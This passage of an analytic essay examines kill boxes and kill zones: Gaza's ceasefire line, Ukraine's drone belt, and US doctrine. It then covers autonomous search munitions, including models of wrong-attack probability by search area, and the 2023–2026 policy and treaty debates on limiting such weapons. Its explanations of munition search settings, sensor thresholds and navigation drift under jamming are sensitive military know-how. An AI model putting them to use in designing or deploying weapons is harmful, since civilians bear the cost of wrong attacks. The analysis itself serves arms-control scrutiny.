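The real figures are unknown, but fewer civilians will cross a line by mistake if it is clearly marked and stays in place. Crossing such a line is therefore much stronger evidence that someone is an enemy than crossing an unmarked line that moves overnight.

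### The ceasefire line since October 2025

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to a "yellow line" that left them in control of 53 percent of Gaza. The army marked the line with concrete blocks. Early in the truce, JNS's *IDF troops open fire on Palestinians who violated Gaza truce* reported the army's account of one crossing. In that account, troops responded to the crossing by trying to disperse the group, and fired because people ignored the warnings and kept approaching.

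The UN human rights office suspects that troops have often fired without challenging people first. It verified 453 killings between the start of the truce and 5 February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line*. Of those killed, 152 were near the line: 102 men, 15 women, 24 boys and 11 girls. The office saw signs that soldiers were shooting presumed civilians merely for being close to the line, which would be a war crime. The high share of men does not show that they were fighters, because the figures would be much the same if troops shot men and drove off women and children. A killing's location alone also does not show why soldiers fired. The army says it fires near the line to stop militant threats.

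*Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, June 2026) reported a dispute within the army. One officer said his battalion commander used to brief troops to "shoot to kill" any adult who crossed the line. Troops were now to follow a procedure for arresting suspects, which allowed at most shots to the legs. Officers attributed the change to criticism of several incidents, including the killing of two aid truck drivers. The army denied changing its rules of engagement and said it had clarified procedures.

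Some officers feared that Hamas would see restraint as weakness, and one complained that drones and large numbers of people were crossing while troops were not getting permission to fire. Yet the officers acknowledged that not everyone who crossed was a terrorist. An arrest procedure suits that uncertainty because it lets soldiers stop and question a person, but it exposes them to more risk if the person is carrying a bomb.

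The line has since moved. In August 2026, *The new directive IDF troops in Gaza received* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that the army had forbidden its troops to expand the area they held. *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation* (deHahn, 2026) reported that by the end of October the UN human rights office put Israeli control at 70 percent of Gaza. People who had pitched their tents at a safe distance could find the line next to them. The head of the UN office in the Palestinian territories said nobody clearly knew where the line began or when it moved.

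On 18 November the Israeli army crossed the Yellow Line to destroy a tunnel in central Gaza. The Times of Israel's *IDF launches rare Gaza operation beyond Yellow Line, orders civilians out* (2026) reported that the authorities had named three numbered blocks and told people there to leave. Shafaq News' *Israel advances beyond Gaza's Yellow Line in ground operation* (2026) cited an Israeli radio source who denied that the army had ordered anyone out of their home. The reports conflict on what the notice required, so some residents probably misunderstood it. Those who stayed kept their civilian protection either way.

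At the start of December the army announced that it had finished a ditch and earth bank along the line in southern Gaza. The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza* put Israeli control at around 70 percent and noted that satellite images had shown some sections outside the original line. A visible barrier should reduce accidental crossings, but it also makes a boundary that the ceasefire describes as temporary look more permanent.

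### The drone "kill zone" in Ukraine

In Ukraine, "kill zone" usually means a belt along the front where drones make movement deadly. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) cites a Ukrainian commander who put its depth at about 25 kilometres on each side of the line, and other assessments of 15 to 20 kilometres. Commanders did not open this belt at a set hour and cannot close it. It widens as drones fly farther and shrinks where jamming or nets stop them. Infantry also use the term for the part of an ambush site where the attackers concentrate their fire.

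| Term | What the boundary means | Who may be attacked inside |
|---|---|---|
| Kill box in US doctrine | Crews need no further coordination with the commander who set it up | Targets that the crew has identified as lawful |
| Free-fire zone in Vietnam | An official had approved fire in advance | The enemy, under the rules; sometimes anyone, in practice |
| "Kill zone" in soldiers' accounts of Gaza | A person inside counts as hostile; the army denies this | Anyone, or any adult man, depending on the unit |
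| "Kill zone" in Ukraine | Drones make movement there deadly | The same people as anywhere else |

A statement that an area is dangerous can become a threat to attack people there. Around the city of Kherson, Telegram channels linked to the Russian military have published maps of a "red zone" and announced that any vehicle moving there is a target. Such an announcement treats presence inside the boundary as evidence of hostility, but a bus driver who has seen the map and still drives his route remains a civilian.

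### Chamayou's objection

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou (2015) argues in *The Kill Box*, a chapter of his book on drones, that the kill box divides the war zone into small spaces that commanders can switch on and off. Within each, "one may fire at will". Because the boxes can be any size and last for any time, he expects states to open them wherever a wanted person turns up, including outside declared wars. A box could then be as small as a single room or body, and states could hunt people anywhere in the world.

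His evidence does not support the claim about firing at will. He quotes the doctrine's waiver of further coordination and a remark that counterinsurgency suits decentralised execution, but neither removes the need to identify a target or cancels the Joint Chiefs of Staff's warning against indiscriminate fire. Forces were also more careful in practice than his phrase suggests. Killer scouts checked what was in the boxes in 1991, and crews in 2003 still had to identify each vehicle.

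Chamayou also conflates two kinds of decision. *Theory of the drone 3*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, summarises Chamayou's account of the meetings at which President Obama approved strikes on named people. Those strikes required high-level approval of each individual, which a kill box does not require. Strikes on unnamed people, chosen for their pattern of behaviour, are closer to a kill box because somebody approves a class of target. But they rely on analysts' observations of what people do and need no boundary.

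Chamayou is right that kill boxes are flexible. He cites a 2005 memo in which RAND's president recommended them to the US defence secretary because commanders could fit them to a city or to open country and open or close them quickly. A smaller box is no worse for the people inside it, because staff can study it more closely. The risk is that officers will open many more boxes when each takes little effort. Still, a component commander can set them up only inside an operational area that higher authorities have already assigned. Chamayou also quotes the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who denies that the United States was entitled to use military force in Pakistan. That depends on whether there was an armed conflict there, which drawing a box could not create.

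Chamayou's description fits the soldiers' accounts of Netzarim much better than it fits the American manuals. Society and Space's *Drone Theory by Grégoire Chamayou* reports his charge that a military can claim to have killed no civilians by registering everyone in a kill zone as a suspected militant. The officers who spoke to Haaretz described almost the same method of counting. The careful practice of 1991 is only limited comfort, because those crews were mostly hunting tanks in a desert. Troops who face fighters in ordinary clothes are much more tempted to treat anyone inside the zone as an enemy. A manual's warning gives civilians little protection unless commanders investigate the deaths that follow.

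## Autonomous weapons confined to an area and a time window

A weapon that searches for targets out of radio contact has only the boundary coordinates loaded before launch, and it stays inside them only as long as its navigation works. A sentry guarding a zone can look again before firing, and a commander can radio the sentry if the boundary moves.

### Building the boundary into the weapon

The Royal Air Force bought the Brimstone missile to destroy columns of tanks. In one mode, it searches for vehicles that the aircrew has never seen. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland's briefing for an American defence association (2006), lists the settings the missile needs before launch: the target's estimated latitude, longitude and altitude; the distances at which to start searching, stop searching and self-destruct; and an attack mode.

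The missile flies towards the estimated position and does not search until it reaches the start-search distance. A crew could set this distance so that the missile passes friendly troops before it starts searching. Once the search begins, its radar sweeps the ground ahead, and the missile homes in on an object that matches its target profile. If the radar has found nothing by the stop-search distance, the missile flies on to its self-destruct point.

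These settings include no time limit, but a missile flying faster than sound covers 10 kilometres in about half a minute, so the distances limit the time as well. A slow munition that can circle for hours needs a clock, or else it searches until the fuel runs out. While a weapon is sweeping new ground, its time limit also sets its area:

area searched = width of the sensor's view × speed × time

A munition that scans a strip half a kilometre wide and flies at 200 kilometres an hour searches 50 square kilometres in half an hour. If it then flies the same route again, the area stays the same but the risk keeps growing, because new vehicles have driven in.

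The target profile determines what the weapon attacks inside the area. Jacques, who taught at the US Air Force Institute of Technology and had managed a project to demonstrate a wide area search munition, describes the software for such a weapon in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002). The software compares each object with stored templates and treats any object that matches none as clutter. Unless the designers add templates for buses and ambulances, the software cannot identify them, and a bus is safe only if its sensor readings do not match a target template.

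A munition that reaches its boundary or time limit without attacking can destroy itself, disarm itself or fly home. Self-destruction prevents the munition from remaining on the ground like a mine, but its fragments still fall, so the staff must also consider what is below. Disarming leaves explosives for somebody to find. Flying home requires fuel, working navigation and troops willing to handle a live warhead when it returns.

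A weapon may also detect a moving target just inside the boundary and follow it out of the area. The area where people are in danger is then larger than the area the weapon searches, as with a torpedo mine.

### Navigation under jamming

Many weapons work out their position from satellite signals, which are so faint that a modest jammer can drown them out. The usual fallback is inertial navigation, in which onboard instruments measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up from the last known position. Small errors also add up, so the computed position drifts until something corrects it. A weapon with a camera or radar can do this by comparing the ground below with a stored map, though open water and fresh snow have few features to compare. False satellite signals can do more harm than jamming because they may shift the computed position without any sign of error.

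If the position error grows by two kilometres an hour and jamming begins half an hour before the search ends, the weapon may finish a kilometre from where its computer places it. In a search square five kilometres on each side, a one-kilometre shift across one edge moves a fifth of the searched area outside the boundary. The staff could allow for this by loading a square that lies a kilometre inside the real boundary on every side, but that leaves only 9 of the 25 square kilometres. In a square 10 kilometres on each side, the same margin leaves 64 of 100. The margin therefore removes a larger share of small areas, which are the ones a staff can study best.

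Michael Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers drift manageable because engineers can measure it in advance and keep a weapon out of places where the error would be too large. This is reasonable as long as the search lasts no longer than was assumed in testing and nobody feeds the weapon false signals.

Clocks are much less of a problem, because even a cheap quartz clock gains or loses only a second or so a day, and jamming does not affect it once it is set. A time limit can therefore end the search of a weapon that has strayed over the boundary, though by then the weapon may already have attacked something there.

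### Harpy

The Israeli Harpy is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead in its body. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there until its receiver picks up a signal that matches one in its library, then dives on the source. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself.

In *Army of None*, Scharre treats Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon because the people who launch it do not know which radar it will hit. He reports that it can search for more than two and a half hours. The American HARM, a missile that also homes in on radars, is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and pilots normally fire it at a known radar.

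Harpy has an unusually good target profile because civilians have little reason to operate anything that transmits like the radar of a missile battery. The chance of hitting a farm truck by mistake should therefore be small. But Harpy's receiver cannot detect people. If the enemy parks the radar next to a school an hour after launch, the signal stays the same. Whoever launches the drone has to estimate the harm to civilians for every place in the area where a radar might turn up during the next two and a half hours, which nobody could do well in a town.

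### Brimstone and the return of the crew

Tanks and trucks are harder to tell apart than radars, and civilians use many more vehicles than radars. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes how a crew can use the Brimstone missile against vehicles beyond the crew's line of sight. The missile searches a set area, which CSIS calls a "kill box". Work uses the same term for the search areas of American munitions. A kill box in this sense is only a setting in a weapon, so a staff would still have to open a kill box in the ordinary sense or coordinate the strike another way.

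Mulholland describes three modes of attack. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In a column attack, three or six missiles count along a line of vehicles so that each engages a different one. In an area attack, a jet releases three to 12 missiles, and each generates its own search area from the single target position the crew loaded and its place in the release order.

Mulholland reports that Brimstone scored 21 hits from 22 trial firings, while Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, gives 30 from 31. According to Think Defence, the targets at the test range in California in October 2005 included tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. Both sets of figures show that the missile could hit armoured vehicles, but neither includes how often it attacked something that was not a target, which matters more on a road that buses also use.

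FlightGlobal (2008) reports that the Brimstone missile had troubled Royal Air Force planners since it entered service, because it chose its own target by radar after launch. Its designers had expected massed enemy armour, but crews in Iraq and Afghanistan were looking for a few fighters among civilians. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence started an urgent programme to add a laser seeker. With the new seeker, somebody points a laser at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection. By December 2008 the modified missile was in service and flying over Iraq.

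The Royal Air Force could in principle have kept the original missile and loaded smaller search areas. Instead, it paid about £10 million for development, and £35,000 to £45,000 for each missile it converted, so that a person would choose the target. This is fairly good evidence that it did not trust a boundary to protect civilians in those wars. The evidence is not conclusive, because Think Defence mentions that crews also needed a small weapon for buildings and other targets without armour, which the original radar could not pick out.

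### Makers' claims and confirmed use

Brimstone kept its fire-and-forget mode after the laser was added. *Brimstone* (2018), a brochure from the manufacturer MBDA, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" as well as fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists both. Think Defence reports that on 19 October 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced clearances supporting the use of the latest version, Brimstone 3, on the Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft. A clearance makes the missile available but does not show that anyone has fired it, or in which mode.

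The best-documented combat use of the radar mode was in Libya in September 2011. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* describes the first large salvo fired in action, with radar guiding each missile to a separate target. Aircraft fired about two dozen missiles at a large group of armoured vehicles that NATO had already located, and crews saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The government thought the salvo had probably destroyed or badly damaged more. Think Defence later reported eight vehicles destroyed, which leaves most of the missiles unaccounted for.

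That attack provides little evidence about searching an area for unseen targets, because people had already found the vehicles. The missiles only had to divide the vehicles among themselves, and if the group was away from civilian traffic, even a poor recognition system would have had little chance of choosing a wrong target.

In Ukraine, machines mostly take over at a later stage. Carey writes that jamming routinely cuts the link between operator and drone near the front. On some drones, the operator locks on to a target, often hundreds of metres before impact, and automated guidance then completes the attack. Carey concludes that the requirement that a person approve every attack is "effectively dead". His example does not support this, because a person still chose the target and the machine only finished the attack. He also acknowledges that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable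 are immune to jamming. Ukraine has said it plans fully autonomous attacks, but this is weaker evidence than confirmed use.

### The American search munitions

The US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile in the early 1980s. A crew fired it along a bearing towards a ship that might be hundreds of kilometres away. If the missile found no ship at the end of its flight, it flew a search pattern over all the water the ship could have reached since launch.

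The area where the target ship could be grows with the square of the delay. A warship travelling at 55 kilometres an hour can be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, and about 9,500 after an hour. A larger circle also holds more neutral ships. The Navy never fired the missile in combat and later withdrew it.

On land, the 1991 Gulf War had shown how hard it was to catch mobile missile launchers. Marzolf, in *Time-Critical Targeting*, blames the US Air Force's procedures, which took so long that targets went back into hiding before they could be hit. A munition already in the air and searching would save that time. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was one such munition. According to Work, it could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It could search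 a larger area when the target was closer, because it arrived with more fuel.

LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy a signal to jam. Work cites the decision as proof of American restraint. The decision also shows that officials did not consider an area limit and a target library sufficient for that weapon.

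The Pentagon did accept the CBU-105, a bomb that chooses vehicles in a much smaller area. It flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small charges, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find its own vehicle. Aircraft used it in Iraq in 2003. It works best over an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, about 0.07 square kilometres, less than a two-thousandth of the area that LOCAAS could search. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group. That distinction is sensible when somebody has looked at the group shortly before. If the information is old, the 40 charges depend on their sensors just as LOCAAS would have.

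### How area affects error

The effect of a larger search area, which worried the officials, can be calculated exactly. Jacques does this for a munition with one warhead that searches an area once for a single stationary target. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) extends the result.

Let *A* be the area in square kilometres. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and the munition recognises the target with probability *R* if it reaches it. Objects that might fool the sensor are scattered at random, and the munition would wrongly attack some of them, at an average rate of *a* per square kilometre. These objects might be civilian trucks, decoys or burnt-out tanks, so not every wrong attack hurts a civilian.

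The munition can reach the target only if it has not already spent itself on something else. Under these assumptions, the chance that it searches s square kilometres without a wrong attack is e^(−as). The target may lie early or late on the route, so Jacques averages this chance over the whole area, which gives (1 − e^(−aA)) ÷ (aA). The three possible outcomes follow:

- chance of hitting the real target = R(1 − e^(−aA)) ÷ (aA)
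- chance of no attack = (1 − R)e^(−aA), because the munition must miss the real target and also pass every other object without attacking
- chance of a wrong attack = whatever remains

The table assumes, for illustration, that R = 0.9 and a = 0.01, or an average of one wrong attack per 100 square kilometres. These are round numbers, not measurements of any weapon. In Jacques's example of a 50-square-kilometre search, the chance of success begins to drop quickly once a rises above 0.01. The last row uses LOCAAS's search area with the same invented error rate, so it does not estimate how LOCAAS would have performed. The last column gives the chance of a wrong attack, 1 − e^(−aA), if the target has already left.

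| Area searched | Hits the target | No attack | Wrong attack | Wrong attack if the target has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sq km | 79.6% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 22.1% |
| 50 sq km | 70.8% | 6.1% | 23.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 sq km | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% | 63.2% |
| 160 sq km | 44.9% | 2.0% | 53.1% | 79.8% |

The munition and its software are the same in every row. A commander who cuts the area from 100 square kilometres to 25 reduces the chance of a wrong attack by two-thirds and makes a hit on the real target more likely. The error rate a and the area A appear in the formulas only as a product, so halving either one has the same effect. A staff can draw a smaller area in minutes, but engineers may need years to halve the error rate.

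A tight boundary is even more valuable when the staff has a rough idea of where the target is. Kish and colleagues give an example in which the target is probably near a known point, the search circle has a radius ten times the typical error in that position, and the chance of a wrong attack may not exceed 20 percent. The sensor then has to be so strict that the munition hits the target less than 6 percent of the time. Their formulas show that a circle with a radius of only two typical errors would still contain the target about 86 percent of the time, though it covers a twenty-fifth of the area. The munition could then hit the target about 54 percent of the time within the same limit.

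### What the boundary cannot fix

A boundary limits the number of objects in the sensor's path that it could mistake for a target, but the staff has to guess that number. Jacques notes that the error rate depends on the target and the terrain. A munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer wrong attacks than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. If the staff assumes a rate of 0.01 for a 50-square-kilometre area but it is market day, the true rate may be 0.02. The chance of a wrong attack is then 39 percent instead of 23, even though the munition has stayed inside the boundary.

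Outdated information about the target does similar harm. A target that is still there partly protects other people, because the munition may use its only warhead on it. If the target has left, the munition keeps searching an area where any object it attacks will be the wrong one. In the 50-square-kilometre case, this also raises the chance of a wrong attack from 23 to 39 percent. In 1991, pilots wasted some bombs on empty Iraqi revetments, but a search munition sent to the same place might have gone on to attack a farmer's lorry.

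With many targets scattered over the area, the boundary has a different effect. Let t be the average number of real targets per square kilometre. Jacques's formulas then give the share of attacks that are wrong as:

a ÷ (Rt + a)

In this model, a smaller area makes an attack less likely but does not change the share of attacks that are wrong. With the same R and a as before, that share is 10 percent if there is one real target per 10 square kilometres, and 53 percent if there is one per 100. This largely explains why a missile that suited a Soviet tank army was the wrong weapon for Afghanistan, where real targets were few and other vehicles were common.

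Making the sensor stricter reduces wrong attacks but causes the munition to miss more real targets. Kish and colleagues model a fairly good sensor that mistakes about 4 percent of other objects for targets when set to recognise 80 percent of real targets, and about 16 percent when set to recognise 95 percent. In a search that passes an average of 25 objects the sensor could mistake for targets, the setting that produces the most hits gives a 54 percent chance of hitting the target and a 32 percent chance of a wrong attack. Capping the chance of a wrong attack at 20 percent lowers the chance of a hit to 48 percent. Either the designer or the mission planner can set this cap, so a commander could decide how strict the sensor should be as well as where the weapon may search.

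Kish and colleagues also let the setting change during the flight. If the only aim is to hit the target, the best plan makes the munition less strict as its time runs out, until it attacks almost anything. An unused munition is wasted, so under that aim there is nothing to lose from a last gamble. They call this "go for broke". A cap on wrong attacks weakens the effect, and in this case changing the setting improves the result by at most 3.4 percent, so a designer could leave it out with little loss. But without such a cap, a time limit would give the designer a reason to make the weapon most dangerous in its final minutes.

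All these figures are for one munition. Jacques notes that planners can raise the chance of success by dividing the area among several. In the example above, four munitions that each search 25 of the 100 square kilometres would hit the target 80 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for one. But three of the four would be searching where there is no target. The average number of wrong attacks would rise from 0.39 to 0.79:

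0.126 + 3 × 0.221 ≈ 0.79

The boundary on the map is the same in both cases, so a commander who approves the area but not the number of munitions has left out a factor that doubles the expected number of mistakes.

Munitions could also check each other's targets. Jacques simulates two munitions that attack only if both report a target. At a high error rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, requiring agreement raises the chance of success from 20 to 49 percent. At a tenth of that error rate, it slightly lowers the chance of success, because the second munition sometimes rejects a real target.

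The simulation assumes that the two munitions make mistakes independently, but Jacques warns that real ones would not. In another of his examples, the average false target fools a munition 10 percent of the time. Once an object has fooled the first munition, the chance that it fools the second is 14.5 percent, because it is probably one of the more deceptive kinds. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about Lieutenant White's jet in 2003 were also prone to the same mistakes as each other. A crew looking through a camera is less likely to repeat a radar's mistakes, so its agreement is better evidence than that of a second identical munition.

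## Limits on area and duration in military policy and treaty talks

When Pentagon leaders declined to field LOCAAS, they worried about how large an area it would search and for how long. American policy on autonomous weapons now has a clause covering both area and duration. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments want similar limits in a treaty. They disagree about whether it is enough for a commander to set the limits before launch, or whether somebody must also be able to intervene afterwards.

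### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires testing to ensure that an autonomous weapon completes its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar clause about time but did not mention area.

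The clause sets no maximum area or duration. A commander may intend a ten-minute search of one crossroads or a day-long search of a province, and the weapon complies in either case if it keeps to the plan. Compliance therefore depends mostly on engineers and testers, who must show beforehand that the weapon will stay within whatever limits it is given. Their tests would detect a munition that drifts a kilometre over its boundary under jamming, but not a boundary that was badly chosen.

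Under the directive, a weapon in difficulty must either stop or ask an operator for input. If jamming cuts off a drone's radio link as well as its satellite signal, the drone cannot ask, so it has to stop. Designers therefore need to give it a way to detect when its position has become too uncertain.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand a weapon, and to intervene and override it when necessary. That is stricter than the clause on time and area, which allows the weapon to end the engagement by itself. The directive also defines operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so it can hardly require supervision of them all. It always requires "appropriate" human judgment, but US officials have deliberately not fixed what "appropriate" means. In the Lieber Institute's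 example, a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input during the fight than a loitering munition over a city.

On 4 May 2026 the Lieber Institute still treated the 2023 version of the directive as current policy. Around that time the Pentagon was resisting the AI company Anthropic's demand for extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's resulting agreement with OpenAI referred to the human-control requirements in existing policy. The department can revise a directive without asking Congress or its allies, so it could also loosen restrictions that depend on one.

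### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions in promoting the law of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would also ban the use of autonomous weapons against people.

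For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross wanted several limits in combination:

- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- the duration, geographical area and scale of use
- the situations of use, for example only places without civilians
- the relationship between people and the machine, so that somebody supervises the weapon and can intervene and switch it off in time.

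A boundary is therefore necessary under this position but not sufficient. An automatic gun that fired at anyone who crossed a fence would fall under the ban on targeting people, no matter how narrow or clearly marked the strip was. An unsupervised Harpy searching for radars over an empty desert would avoid that ban and satisfy most of the limits, but it would still fail the requirement for human supervision.

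Limiting targets to objects that are "military by nature" excludes those that become military objectives only through their use. A tank or a missile battery's radar is a military objective because of what it is. A civilian lorry becomes one when an army uses it to carry shells, and stops being one after the army hands it back. A house becomes one while snipers are firing from it. A crew might notice that the snipers have left, but a weapon that recognises the shape of the house would still attack. Under this limit, the weapon could attack military trucks in a kill box but not a hired lorry carrying the same load, which a human crew might lawfully bomb.

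### The expert group's drafts

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. They later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

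In its 2023 report, the group advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Between 2024 and 2026, the group met for 30 more days to formulate "elements of an instrument", which might become a treaty or something weaker. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round.

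The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained the fullest set of boundaries. Under it, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the scale of the operation, including the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Another clause would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

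Suppose a military staff opens a kill box over a valley from noon until four and sends in a search drone. To follow this draft, the staff would program the drone with the kill box's boundaries and hours, which vehicles it may attack, and how many attacks it may make. The drone must not be able to change these settings significantly by itself, for instance by learning during the flight. Without that condition, the software could extend the search area beyond what the commander had approved.

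The December draft required more than the boundary. It prohibited any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. But it did not require anyone to watch the weapon in flight. States were to ensure that weapons could be deactivated in time "and/or" had a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. A drone with no radio but a working self-destruct timer would therefore have met the condition.

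### Which limits to keep

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the chair had proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records that Denmark welcomed the deletion and that Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross asked for the reference to be restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the point but thought the explicit wording was more useful. It wanted commanders to be able to cap the number of attacks a weapon makes before somebody has to authorise it again.

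Such a cap would matter most for a reusable weapon, such as a sentry gun or a drone with several missiles. A munition with one warhead can attack only once, so when a staff sends several, only a limit on the total number of attacks in the operation would help.

China's delegate called the draft's wording on scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and proposed keeping only the types of targets. In China's view, an attack is legitimate if it meets principles such as distinction, and different battles call for different ways of meeting them. The Red Cross pointed out that the draft measures prescribed no particular size or duration, and that armed forces already apply such measures to their weapons. China's objection would be fair if the draft had set a fixed maximum, because a search area that is reasonable over the open ocean might be reckless around a town.

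Governments also disagreed about how binding the list should be. Israel wanted to add "where appropriate" before the measures and present them as practical tools. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Finland saw them as examples. The Red Cross considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with details that varied from case to case. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

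Even on the strict reading, "can" does not require users to limit every operation. The Red Cross explained that the word requires only that they be able to do so. A commander could therefore have a weapon with a timer and leave the timer off. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross went further and asked for actual limits on duration and area.

### Deciding before launch

The sharpest disagreement was over a sentence in the chair's proposal that allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law of war. A commander exercises direct control by watching the weapon and stopping it when necessary, and indirect control by setting its area, hours and targets before launch.

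Israel thought even this proviso went too far, because it might require a person to make a determination for each use. Its delegate argued that people can exercise judgment in designing a system, setting its operational parameters, planning a mission and deciding to activate the weapon. No other position recorded in the debate comes as close to treating a boundary as sufficient. But Israel did not claim that every boundary would be sufficient, since the use of the weapon would still have to comply with the law.

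Norway had the opposite concern. It read the proposal as suggesting that a decision before activation is enough, which would be true only in some cases. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, so an attacker may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgments, including after such a reassessment. Pakistan feared that the determination could replace control. A commander could satisfy the text by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even with no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

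Suppose the staff has good reason at noon to expect only military traffic in the valley. At two o'clock it learns that buses are evacuating a town along the same road. The drone's timer does not protect them, because it ends the search only at four. Israel could say that the decision at noon was careful and that the drone's settings reflected it. Under Norway's position, the new information may require another decision, and the staff must be able to act on it, perhaps by recalling the drone.

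Singapore argued that a requirement to retain this ability throughout the operation would be impossible to meet in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Both are strong objections to continuous human control, but Norway had said it was not asking for that. Its delegate explained that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that moment. The law would rarely require a second decision during a missile interception that takes a few seconds, but it might well require one during a search that lasts for hours.

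The Red Cross took a similar middle position. It held that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but agreed with several governments that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A tight boundary might provide enough control over the effects when little can change inside it before the weapon's search ends, but the Red Cross did not accept a boundary without the other measures.

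### The report of September 2026

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to another United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph that some delegations thought read too much like a treaty. Austria regretted this because the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other issues. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability, which remained in the text.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the document as non-binding and reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to the design and development of weapons, and to ethical considerations.

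The loss of predictability and reliability matters for boundaries because, as with the search munitions, a staff cannot judge the danger of a search area without knowing roughly how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing there.

Human Rights Watch also maintains that the final text covers only the law of war, not international law as a whole. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, records the chair giving a slightly broader summary. He describes a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had understood similar wording to include human rights law where it applies in war.

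The chair's summary confirms that the report still characterises lethal autonomous weapons, contains prohibitions, and specifies how people exercise control and judgment, along with measures for doing so. It also retains the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. France and the United States gave compatible accounts.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the words on duration and geographical scope survived. On the afternoon before adoption, Türkiye was still referring to a numbered list of measures that included one on mission parameters. A week later, France said that limits on a weapon's power to change those parameters were among the missing elements. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. So delegations changed the list in the last hours, and anyone citing it for a limit on area would need to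 check the final document, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The chair also settled that a weapon remains within the definition if it selects which objects in a class to attack. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, he distinguishes a class of targets from a "specific group of targets" that people have identified, such as a particular formation. A drone sent to find military trucks in a kill box would therefore count as autonomous, even though a commander had fixed the class, the area and the hours. The CBU-105 may fall outside the definition because a person selects the group of vehicles, which is also why the Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous.

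The texts compare as follows. None fixes a maximum number of square kilometres or hours.

| Text | What it limits | Who sets the limits | Whether someone must supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Time frame and area of engagements, and other operational conditions | Commander and operator | Not in every case; a weapon that cannot keep to the limits must stop or get operator input |
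| Red Cross position (2021) | Types of targets, duration, area, scale and situations; bans unpredictable weapons and the targeting of people | The treaty for the bans; users for the limits on a particular attack | Yes, with the ability to intervene and deactivate in time |
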